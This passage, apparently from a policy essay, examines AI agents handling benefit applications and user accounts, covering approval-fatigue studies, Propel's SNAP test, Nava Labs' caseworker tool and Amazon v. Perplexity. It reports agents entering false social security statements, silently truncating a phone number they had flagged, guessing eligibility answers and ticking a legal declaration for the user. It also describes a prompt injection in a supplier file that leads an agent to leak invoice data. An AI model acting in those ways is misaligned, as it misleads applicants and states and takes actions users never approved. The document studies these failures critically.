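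A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided each time. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Participants in every group reported high control over the agent, and Yan found no reliable difference between the groups' ratings. A government survey that asked users whether they felt in control would therefore not reveal that they were approving excessive actions.

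*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers some reasons for this. The user has to pursue her own goal while also checking whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. She is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own. Professionals may be prone to these biases too. If the Liverpool tools tell an adviser which young people need help before she has met any of them, she will still make the decision, as the government promises, but she may be anchored to the software's suggestion.

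### Fewer confirmation steps, in better places

One reply is that these failures come from badly designed approval, and that people would do better with a few well-chosen questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and it lists alternatives to approving each action. People could review a plan before the agent starts, edit what it proposes or redirect it midway, and the agent could flag irreversible steps.

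*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent should ask its user for confirmation. The researchers first watched eight people use agents that asked only at the end of a task, and seven disliked it. When something had gone wrong, users had to read back through the history, find the mistake, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 30, a check at the end means redoing 28 steps, while a check at step 10 means redoing 8. But each check also takes time, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. The model balances the time spent checking against the time spent fixing mistakes, and places the checks where they minimise the expected total.

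In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. This is good evidence that a few checks are better than one, but weaker evidence that a few are better than many, because no group in the test confirmed every step. The model also measures time and assumes that the agent can redo the work. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet, but a benefits office that receives the wrong income figure may act on it before the error is corrected.

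Asking users for permission at the planning stage looks promising. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans and have opinions about them. AI Studio also asks at this stage, with a single swipe that starts the whole plan. But *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using an agent for everyday tasks, found that involving users in planning sometimes made the plan worse. Involving them during the work clearly helped in only one task, where the agent tended to choose the wrong travel itinerary and users could see and correct the error.

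Placing the questions better isn't enough by itself. For Yan's third group, a model screened the agent's actions and referred only ten to people for approval, including all seven that went too far. It would be hard to place the questions much better, yet people still approved 46% of the excessive actions, no improvement on the group that faced all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting the number could help more over a month of real use, but people would still need to understand what they are approving.

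The content of the permission prompt seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested actions that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a normal permission prompt gives the user no reason to object.

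Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, with twenty people using each of four designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
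| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from stating the consequence could be chance, since each group had only twenty people and the margin of error includes zero. Better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one, which is a good reason to use them sparingly. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew they were there to judge requests and half of those they saw were unsafe. In ordinary use unsafe requests would be much rarer, and people would probably be less alert.

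So some protection has to work without the user noticing anything. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as a gate that blocks actions instead of asking about them. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. The drawback is that someone other than the user then decides what counts as unsafe. Anthropic also warns that its automated check doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. A gate suits limits the user has already set, such as "totals only", but a family can't learn from it whether a move is permanent.

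For the father's blue badge, the agent could look up the rules and fill in the form without asking permission. It would stop once, before sending anything, and show a one-sentence notice that continuing would send his hospital letter, including the diagnosis, to the new council and end his current badge. If he had asked the agent to share only his address, the gate would block the letter even if his daughter swiped. A benefit claim would need another stop at the legal declaration, because ticking that box makes a promise in the applicant's name.

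## Consumer agents filling in US food assistance applications

The UK's agent exists mainly as sketches and pilots, but Americans can already ask a commercial agent to apply for benefits. Propel, a benefits app company, tried this in 2026 with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Both accepted the task of applying for food assistance for an invented woman, but they entered false answers and ticked a legal declaration for her.

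The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many people still call food stamps, gives low-income households money for food on a payment card. It paid out roughly $95 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of how well AI models advise people about the programme. The federal government funds the benefits and states run the programme, ten of them through counties or regions. A family that qualifies in one state may not qualify in another.

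### Why a small error can cost a household its benefits

Applicants for food assistance fill in a long form, send proof of things like income, and attend an interview. Many applications fail for reasons that have little to do with need. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the outcomes of applications in Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019. The county approved 43.5% of them and rejected only 6.5% because the household was ineligible. It rejected 33.7% because the applicant missed the interview, and another 8.3% because proof of income was missing.

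Some of the people who missed interviews had probably found work or lost interest, but others would have qualified. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 65,000 Los Angeles applicants, in which approvals rose by six percentage points when applicants could start a flexible interview themselves. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel) reports that denials for procedural reasons increase households' debt and missed payments and lower their credit scores.

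A mistake on the form can lead to the same result. If the phone number is wrong, the office can't call to arrange or hold the interview. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that slightly different income figures on two aid applications can get someone removed from a programme they qualify for.

### What Propel asked the agents to do

Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes the test. The company opened new top-tier accounts, switched off memory and personalisation, and wrote plain prompts without careful instructions. The shortest was "Apply for food stamps for me."

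A longer prompt described the applicant as Jane Smith, born on 1 January 2000. She is single, lives alone and has no job or income. She has $5,000 in her current account and pays $1,000 a month in rent from savings. Propel used the local SNAP office's address as hers and told the agents to fill in the application without submitting it. By Propel's count, the agents had nine facts to enter: name, address, date of birth, phone number, email, rent, income, living situation and account balance.

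Both agents found the official sites, California's BenefitsCal and Florida's MyACCESS, although neither site uses the phrase "food stamps". They entered most of the nine facts correctly and inferred a postcode that Propel had left out. They could pause and go back, and Claude warned that the site would log the user out after 15 minutes. But neither completed an application within an hour without help. They clicked in the wrong places and repeated the same steps until the testers stepped in.

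| Task | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest prompt | Started at once, then paused to ask about signing in | Refused to apply, but agreed to help fill in the form |
| Address | Asked the user to confirm the unit number | Froze the page while trying to work a drop-down menu |
| Phone number with one digit too many | Dropped the last digit without comment | Identified the problem, then dropped the last digit anyway |
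| Marital status | Entered "single" | Gave contradictory answers |
| Social security number | Wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later | Stated that she had applied for one and didn't have it yet |
| Paperless communication | Chose it as the "eco-friendly" option | Chose it after confusing it with email notifications |
| Legal declaration | Ticked it | Ticked it |
| Bank statement | Uploaded it but missed a mismatch with the form | Couldn't upload it but pointed out the mismatch |

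Propel describes the test as exploratory and not a proper, reproducible evaluation. It involved no real applicants, Propel submitted no applications, and the article doesn't report how many times each agent tried each task. OpenAI and Anthropic have updated their products since, so a newer version may well be able to use the drop-down menu. Propel also has some interest in the result, because it argues for specialised benefits agents and works in that market. The test is good evidence of the kinds of mistake an agent can make on a benefit form, but it can't show how often agents make them now.

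### Wrong facts, choices and promises

Better models should fix some of these failures, but not all of them.

The phone number is wrong, and the error began with the user, whose prompt contained eleven digits. An agent can't know which digit is extra, so it should have asked. Claude's behaviour is the more worrying of the two because it had already identified the problem. The statements about the social security number are worse, because Jane had never mentioned one, and leaving the field blank would have been honest. Propel attributes these statements to a conflict between finishing the job and avoiding sensitive data.

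Both agents also tended to guess when the prompt didn't contain an answer, even on questions that affect eligibility or the size of the benefit. Propel accepts that many of the guesses were statistically reasonable, though such guesses can still harm unusual applicants. If an agent assumes that a 26-year-old has no disability, it will usually be right, but a disabled applicant could lose a deduction for medical costs and get less money for food.

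The way to fix wrong facts is to check them. Ordinary software can reject a phone number of the wrong length, and an agent can compare the form with a bank statement, as Claude did. If the agent has nothing to check an answer against, it can ask the user or leave the field blank.

Checking doesn't help with paperless communication, because no document records whether Jane wants letters. A more accurate model would do no better than these two. The agent has to ask her, or leave the site's default in place and tell her so. The choice matters because, with the wrong phone number on file and no letters in the post, email could be the only way for Jane to hear about her interview.

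The agents could also have offered her the choice of submitting a partial application first. A SNAP application is legally valid with only a name, an address and a signature. That isn't enough for a decision, but it sets the filing date and starts the state's 30-day deadline. Both agents followed the advice on the websites and continued with the full form, which was sensible given Propel's instructions. But someone with no food in the house might prefer to send the short version tonight and the rest tomorrow, so an agent that knows about this option should mention it.

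By ticking the box for the legal declaration, the agents confirmed that Jane had read a "Statement of Understanding" she had never seen. This would have been false even if every other answer on the form had been right. A general question such as "Shall I continue?" wouldn't fix it, because she could agree without learning that the next page contained a promise. The agent has to stop, show her the text and let her tick the box. She may well tick it without reading, as people do with paper forms, but she will at least know that she has made a promise.

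### How well models know the rules

An agent that asks questions also has to know which ones matter. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tests a similar skill in its Public Benefits Bench, though the models only give advice and don't fill in forms. SNAP experts helped prepare 459 questions from across the country, such as whether a one-off work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. Vals AI uses 230 of them for its published scores. One AI model plays the client and answers follow-up questions from the model being tested, while another marks the advice against an expert checklist with about seven points per question.

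On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and Wonder Full with 73.75%. The top score had risen almost nine percentage points in four months, from 68.1% in the original study, published in June. Scores are the percentage of checklist points earned, so an answer can earn six points out of seven and still leave out the deadline the client needed.

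Vals AI compared the marking model with human experts on 124 checklist points, and its marks matched theirs on about 81%. The model was too strict 15 times and too lenient 7 times, so the scores may slightly understate the quality of the advice.

In the June study, models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer without talking to the client or searching the web. Web search alone raised the average to 32.7%, a conversation with the client alone raised it to 52.7%, and both together raised it to 58.4%. Hearing about the client's circumstances helped the models far more than looking up the rules. The guessing in Propel's test therefore looks like a serious fault, since ChatGPT and Claude could have asked Jane about anything they didn't know.

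Income and household composition are central to a SNAP application, but they were two of the weaker topics, averaging about 55% even with search and conversation. The models also had trouble with local office procedures, many of which states don't publish. Claude Opus 5 works for about 30 minutes on each question, so a family with several questions could wait for hours.

### When TurboTax applied for its users

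In 2015, Intuit's TurboTax submitted SNAP applications for its users through a feature called Benefit Assist. The feature used people's tax information to check whether they might qualify for SNAP and offered to apply for them. Intuit said 30 million Americans could use it.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, learned about Intuit's Benefit Assist when states began asking what to do with the forms. Its *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) instructed states to process any application with a name, an address and a signature, even if other pages were missing. The agency also admitted that it had no legal power to make Intuit change or stop the service and could only talk to the company. An application that an AI agent prepares today could meet the same minimum, and a state would then have to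 process it, regardless of how many others arrived that week.

Propel reports that Intuit named itself the applicants' authorised representative. The federal memo doesn't mention this and treats the applicants as having signed for themselves, using a mouse or a finger. Both accounts could be true, since one form can carry an applicant's signature and a representative's name. If so, people who opened a tax program to get a refund may have appointed a company to act for them, and become liable for its mistakes, without realising it.

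Benefit Assist also produced misleading results. North Carolina DHHS's *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), a letter from the state's health department to county directors, warned that the tool appeared to calculate benefits incorrectly. Some applicants believed they were eligible because of its results. Households already receiving SNAP were applying again, expecting the amount it showed instead of the amount their caseworker had calculated.

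Intuit stopped submitting applications on 30 January. According to North Carolina's letter, the company agreed on 2 February to let the state review a new version before switching it on. Four days later, the state found that the service was back and was sending users to ePASS, the state's own application site. Intuit had broken its promise about the review, but sending applicants to the state's own form was better for them. In effect, Intuit had changed from their representative to something closer to an assister.

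### Propel's four principles

Propel wants AI agents to start as assisters, because software can't bear liability and human assisters have worked in benefit programmes for decades. It proposes four principles.

Agents should identify themselves so that a state can tell which applications had AI help and track whether those applications fail more often. California's BenefitsCal can already record this, while other states might need a cover page. Agents should help with applications but not sign them. Users should always have direct access to their own accounts, whatever access they have given the agent, and should be able to review any information that could affect their eligibility or benefit amount. Propel is working on a public standard for benefits agents based on these ideas.

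The principles would have prevented much of what went wrong in Propel's test. Jane would have seen the guesses and the false statements about her social security number before they reached the state. But a phone number doesn't affect whether someone is eligible, so an agent could follow the rule on review and never show Jane the number it had shortened. Contact details and the choice of paperless communication belong on the list of things users must check, given how many applications fail because of a missed interview.

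Propel's "Assist, don't sign" rule is also weaker than it sounds. Under its full wording, an agent should never sign or tick a legal acknowledgment unless the user also sees the complete text. An agent could comply by displaying two pages of legal language and ticking the box itself a second later. It would be safer to have the user tick the box every time.

### A user who can't follow the form

Even the stricter version depends on the user understanding what they are signing. An applicant might be a man of 70 who reads little English and has begun to forget things. An agent can translate the declaration, read it aloud and explain it in simple words, which a paper form can't do. But he can't tell whether the explanation is right, and the best model still misses almost a quarter of the points on Vals AI's checklists. He may tick the box with no idea what he has promised, even though the agent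 has followed the principle exactly.

Letting the agent sign for the applicant wouldn't take the risk away from him. If the form contained a mistake, the state could still ask him for the money back, and nobody who understood the declaration would have checked the answers. But there is a serious objection to forbidding the agent to sign. The applicant needs food now, and a rule that leaves him with an unfinished form protects him from a legal problem he may never have. The people who can't manage the form are also often the ones who most need the benefit.

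He needs a person to help him, and the agent should help him find one. A relative could become his authorised representative if he names them in writing. According to Mass Legal Services, a signed and dated note is enough in Massachusetts to let a food pantry, a legal service or a trusted relative help with a SNAP case without becoming the representative. He would have to understand whom he was trusting, but that is much easier than understanding the whole form.

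Meanwhile, he could send the short application with his name, address and signature. That would start the 30 days and give him far less to misunderstand. Propel's principles don't include this kind of handover to a person, but they should. An agent that sees only typed replies will still often miss the signs that someone is confused.

### An agent with a caseworker in charge

Nava Labs, part of a US company that builds digital services for governments, put a person in charge of its form-filling assistant from the start. The assistant is for caseworkers who help families apply for benefits. Nava developed it with Amplifi, a technology non-profit, and tested it at the Children and Families Commission in Riverside County, California. A Google programme provided $1.5 million. Frontline staff at the commission spent about half their time on benefit applications, according to Route Fifty's *How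 an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025).

The caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the web address of the form. The agent looks through the county's records and lists what is missing, so the caseworker can ask the client about it first. It then fills in the form in its own browser. If it reaches a gap it shouldn't guess at, such as income or a Social Security number, it stops and asks. At the end, it lists every field with the source of its answer and marks the answers it inferred. Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* adds that the caseworker can use buttons to stop the agent or take over its browser at any time.

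The agent isn't allowed to submit the application or decide whether anyone is eligible. Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* explains that the agent could technically have submitted applications, but that the team left this step to the caseworker and client in order to preserve trust and accountability. The agent may still raise a question, for example if a man over 70 appears to be applying for pregnancy support.

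An early version made the kind of guess that Propel complained about. It answered "No" to a question about homelessness because it found a mailing address on the client's file. Caseworkers objected that people can have a mailing address without having a home. The client could also have given the right answer if someone had shown her the question.

Twenty staff were testing the tool in a pilot planned for February to June 2026, according to the project page for Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant*. Nava Labs (2026) confirmed in August that the pilot was over and that caseworkers had used the tool with real families. The reported results are mostly impressions. Caseworkers described large time savings in the earlier usability tests. During the pilot, a staff member told reporters that the tool left more time for conversation, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise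 for California caseworkers’ service delivery*. Staff also found the agent's running commentary distracting, so Nava hid it behind a menu. Nava's written accounts don't include an error rate or a count of approved applications, so they can't show whether more families got benefits.

Nava does count how often caseworkers press "Stop" or "Take control", and treats this as a measure of trust and accuracy. A low count is ambiguous, though. It could mean that the agent rarely goes wrong, or that caseworkers have stopped looking. Nava knows about the second possibility and uses confirmation steps sparingly to avoid approval fatigue. (The project page's claim that the caseworker "approves every step" therefore seems to overstate things.)

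An experiment with similar workers gives a better idea of how useful a caseworker's review is. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Thirty-one worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct. When 96% to 100% of the suggestions were correct, caseworkers got about 76% right.

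Caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions from the chatbot even on easy questions, most of which they answered correctly on their own. A wrong suggestion cut their accuracy on those questions by two-thirds. They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, their accuracy was only 65% even when every suggestion was correct, up from 22% without the chatbot.

These questions were about policy, and no client was present. Caseworkers would probably catch more of the mistakes in Propel's test than these results suggest, because they could check details such as a phone number with the client. They are less likely to catch a plausible misreading of the rules. Nava's source labels should help by showing which answers to check first, but its published guides don't report a test of whether they do.

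Families can also go back to the caseworker when an application fails. Nava acknowledges that clients live with the consequences of what the agent does, even though caseworkers are responsible for it. Its guides describe the caseworker's approvals in detail but don't explain how clients agree to let an agent read their files. The software also records browser sessions for auditing, which makes the agent's actions easier to trace but reduces privacy.

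Propel estimates that more than 10 million Americans have access to a browser agent. Most of those who use one to apply for food stamps will fill in the form without a caseworker's help.

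## Whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent into an account

A browser agent that fills in a benefit form usually works inside the applicant's own account, on a website that belongs to someone else. The applicant may want the agent in the account when the site's owner doesn't. The first case in which a US appeals court considered agents under the federal hacking law was about shopping, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In that case, Amazon is suing Perplexity, a US company that makes an AI search engine and an agentic browser, Comet, to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts.

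### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's reply

The Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet, can find and buy products on Amazon for a user who has logged in. Amazon had already objected in November 2024 to an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which follows Amazon's complaint, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the shop until the two companies reached terms. Perplexity is in a stronger position with Comet than with "Buy with Pro" because Comet's users shop through their own accounts.

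Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and told Perplexity that agents must act openly. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused the company of breaking their earlier agreement and trying to conceal the agent. It sued four days later. The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon calling Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also alleged that Comet might put customers' data at risk, and it asked for damages and a court order, Customer Experience Dive reported.

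Amazon argued publicly that an app that buys things for customers should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that people have a right to an assistant that acts for them, and that Amazon would rather show them adverts and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon and Perplexity both have money at stake. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle may skip the ads Amazon sells in its search results, while Perplexity wants shopping to start in its browser. The delivery comparison is imperfect because a delivery app puts its own business between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Comet's user is already Amazon's customer. She is more like someone who sends an assistant to the shop with her card, although a shopkeeper can usually ask an assistant to leave too.

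### What the courts have decided

On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and its California equivalent. She barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. According to FindLaw, she distinguished the customer's permission from Amazon's authorisation.

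Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Its users had given it access to their Facebook accounts, but the court held that the company had to stop using that access once Facebook told it to. The judges compared this to a safe deposit box. A friend can lend you the key, but you also need the bank's permission to enter the building.

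The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order within days, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March, and a three-judge panel cancelled it on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the panel's reasoning. The hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel decided that the Assistant is a tool, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon with its help. Perplexity only receives screenshots and returns instructions, which in the panel's view is not by itself accessing Amazon's servers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

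The judges were also concerned that Amazon's broad reading of the hacking law, which carries criminal penalties, could make customers criminals for using an agent. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that this concern led the panel to apply the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had also urged the court to reject the broader reading. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

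The panel ruled only on the meaning of "access" and on the evidence about Comet, so the ruling is narrower than Rijo's article suggests in claiming that no statute now lets websites bar agent traffic. The panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also limits the holding to the facts before the court. One of those facts is that Comet runs on the customer's own computer. If an agent opened Amazon from its developer's servers, the case would look more like *Power Ventures*, and a court might find that the developer was the one gaining access.

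On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If those servers did more than the judges believed, the question of who accesses Amazon could reopen. The case is back in the district court, which appears not to have ruled on the new complaint as of early December 2026.

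So far, at least on these facts, Perplexity does not break the hacking laws when a customer lets in its agent, even though Amazon forbids it. The result may be different under contract law. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which customers accept when they use the site. The day before it amended its complaint, Amazon began relying on those terms to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

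Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling in McCarthy's post, asks what it means for customers. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon could in theory pursue them instead of Perplexity. Amazon seems unlikely to sue a customer over a purchase such as a kettle, but it could close her account, which might be a much greater loss to her than the purchase.

### Working inside the user's own login

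Suppose a customer asks Comet to reorder her dog's food. She is already logged in to Amazon, so her browser has a session, a temporary pass that saves her from entering her password on every page. According to the court's opinion, as excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Comet's Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Her browser then carries out the next step, such as opening a product page, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete.

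McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) told the judges in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to Rijo, the panel found this consistent with both companies' descriptions of the system. Every request therefore reaches Amazon from the customer's computer and in her session.

Perplexity says a user's password stays on her device. That offers some protection, but a screenshot of an account page can still show Perplexity her address and what she has bought. The session also lets the agent do nearly everything she can do on the site. She can tell it to buy one bag and spend no more than $40, but Amazon doesn't receive that limit and would accept an order for ten.

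Users also depend on the developer to honor their privacy settings. In *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, Chen (2026) reports a dispute over the switch meant to control Comet's access to browsing history. According to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even with the switch off and the assistant unopened. No court has yet tested this claim, but few users could check for themselves whether the switch works.

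Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Hiding a password from the model makes it harder to leak, but doesn't reduce what the agent can do once it has logged in.

### Giving the agent a credential of its own

A site can instead issue the agent its own credential. Many sites already do this for ordinary apps through OAuth, a standard that lets a travel app add flights to someone's calendar without her password. A tax office could do something similar for an agent correcting a taxpayer's address.

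The agent would send the taxpayer to the tax office's own login page, where she would sign in herself. The office would then show her which agent was asking and what it wanted to do, such as read her current address and submit a new one before Friday. If she agreed, the office would issue a token, a string of characters that the agent must present with every request.

The office would check each request against what she had approved. An agent with permission to change her address could not read her income, even if the model decided it would be helpful. The office would record both names each time. If she changed her mind, she could cancel the token on the office's website and keep using her own login.

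Much of the technology for this exists. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an extension published in 2020, lets a token name both a person and whoever is acting for them. But someone still has to register the agents and describe the permissions in words people understand.

| | Shared login | Separate credential |
|---|---|---|
| What the site sees | The user's session, with no reliable sign of who is clicking | The user and the agent, on every request |
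| What the user can limit | Whatever the agent's settings and her instructions cover, if the agent obeys them | Particular actions, records and dates, which the site enforces |
| How she withdraws access | She turns the agent off or ends the session it uses | She cancels the agent's credential and keeps her own login |
| What an investigator can reconstruct | What happened in the account, but not who did it without records from the agent's developer | What happened and who did it, but not why without the developer's records |

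The last row would matter if ten bags of dog food arrived and the customer denied ordering them. With a shared login, Amazon's records would show her computer and her session, but not whether she, the agent or a teenager at the keyboard had placed the order. With a separate credential, the records would show that the agent placed it. Amazon would still need the agent's log to learn whether she had asked for ten bags or the agent had misread "10 kg".

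A separate credential gives the user more control, but only the site's owner can issue it, and an owner who doesn't want agents has little reason to. It also adds another approval screen, and people in the experiments on permission prompts approved many requests they shouldn't have. The site also decides how narrow the permissions are. If a benefits office offers a single permission called "manage my case", the user has to give the agent about as much access as a shared login would.

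### How Australia is preparing for citizens' agents

Australian officials expect people to send agents to the government's websites, and don't think they are ready. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports on a conference on the Gold Coast on 14 September 2026, where officials from the Australian Taxation Office and from Services Australia, which runs welfare payments and the Medicare health programme, said they foresaw citizens' agents dealing directly with government agents.

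Mark Sawade, the Australian tax office's chief information officer, imagined a taxpayer telling her personal agent to fill in her return in mid-July, soon after the tax year ends. Her agent would then communicate with other agents across the government. Jonathon Thorpe, the deputy chief executive of Services Australia, thought an agent with information about someone's circumstances could find the right services fairly well.

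Both said this was still a long way off. Thorpe's first concern was identity, because the government lacks "the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", especially for ordinary citizens. He expects someone to solve this problem. He also asked what responsibility the government has when it interacts with an agent whose user chose its limits badly.

These preparations mostly still involve working out what to build. Sawade argued that agencies should start thinking about the building blocks now, or they would take an incredibly long time to be ready. Thorpe thought that agents inside an organisation would in some ways be much easier, and Services Australia is looking at AI that supports its contact centre staff. Internal agents avoid the problem of unknown agents seeking access from outside, though Thorpe noted that someone still has to be responsible for deploying them.

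Accountants offer a useful comparison with AI agents. An accountant who logs in with a client's password appears in the tax office's records as the client. The client can't restrict the accountant to this year's return, and if a false deduction turns up later, the records won't show which of them entered it. In Australia, registered tax agents can instead sign in to a separate online service with their own digital identity, and most businesses have to nominate a tax agent before that agent can act for them. The tax office can therefore see which practice lodged a return and block that practice without blocking its clients.

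An agent in a browser currently works like an accountant who logs in with a client's password. Giving the agent its own login would let the records show which actions it took, but a registered tax agent also has a professional reason to be careful, because they could lose their licence. Software has no such reason, so the tax office would need to register both the software and a company that is accountable for it.

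### Choosing a helper and knowing who acts

Users have good reasons to want to choose their own agent. Someone with poor eyesight, or a carer with no free evenings, may be able to complete a long form only with an agent's help. If every site could refuse any agent, users would be limited to the agents that site owners liked. Amazon's advertising business, for example, gives it a reason to dislike agents that save shoppers money.

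A site has to protect a user's account from other people. Software that logs in and changes her delivery address might be acting for her or for a thief who has her password, and a shared login makes it hard to tell which. This protection also benefits other customers. But the site could meet most of this need by identifying which agent is acting, without banning agents in general.

Amazon therefore has a good case that agents should identify themselves. But identifying themselves makes agents easier to refuse, and Amazon wants the power to refuse them too. A duty to identify would be fairer if sites' power to refuse were limited. A site could then turn away an agent that had leaked passwords or ignored its users' limits, but not one that merely skipped the adverts. Someone would have to judge the disputes that companies would certainly raise under such a rule.

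Goldman sees drawbacks to either legal rule. If sites can enforce any barrier they write into their terms, people will have to check every site they visit to see whether they may use ordinary tools there. But taking that power away would leave site owners without a defense they need against attacks. He also expects owners to claim more of that power than they need, which is a good reason not to let them define its limits alone.

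The balance is different in public services. Amazon's customer can buy her dog food elsewhere, but a taxpayer has only one tax office, so refusing her helper does more harm. Letting in an impostor does more harm as well, because the account may hold her income, bank details and family circumstances. A separate credential seems the best answer to both problems. Ukraine's ban on users' bots on the Diia portal is simpler to administer, but takes away the choice of helper. (Universities that want to block agents from Canvas have a further interest, because they need to know whether the student did the work.)

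Until governments issue such credentials, many people will keep using shared logins. A record of AI help like the one in California's BenefitsCal depends on honest answers, which people will give only if admitting they used an agent doesn't count against them.

### Why a valid mandate doesn't prevent a wrong application

Even a perfect credential proves only that the user authorized the agent and that the agent is acting within that authority, so the agent can still fill in a form wrongly.

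An agent with valid permission can still make a harmful mistake. If California had issued ChatGPT a credential that named both the agent and Jane Smith, the fictional applicant in Propel's test, and covered one application for food assistance, ChatGPT could still have shortened her phone number, as it did in the test. The state's software would have found the credential valid and accepted the form. Jane could then have missed the call about her interview.

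Narrower permissions help to some extent. A taxpayer could let her agent fill in a return but not lodge it, so that she can read it first. But permissions describe kinds of action, and errors are often in the details. Permission to lodge a tax return would also cover a return with a false deduction. She may also choose the wrong permission. If she ticks "fill in and lodge" when she only wanted a draft, the agent can lodge an unfinished return against her wishes without exceeding its permissions. Thorpe's question about badly set limits concerns cases like this.

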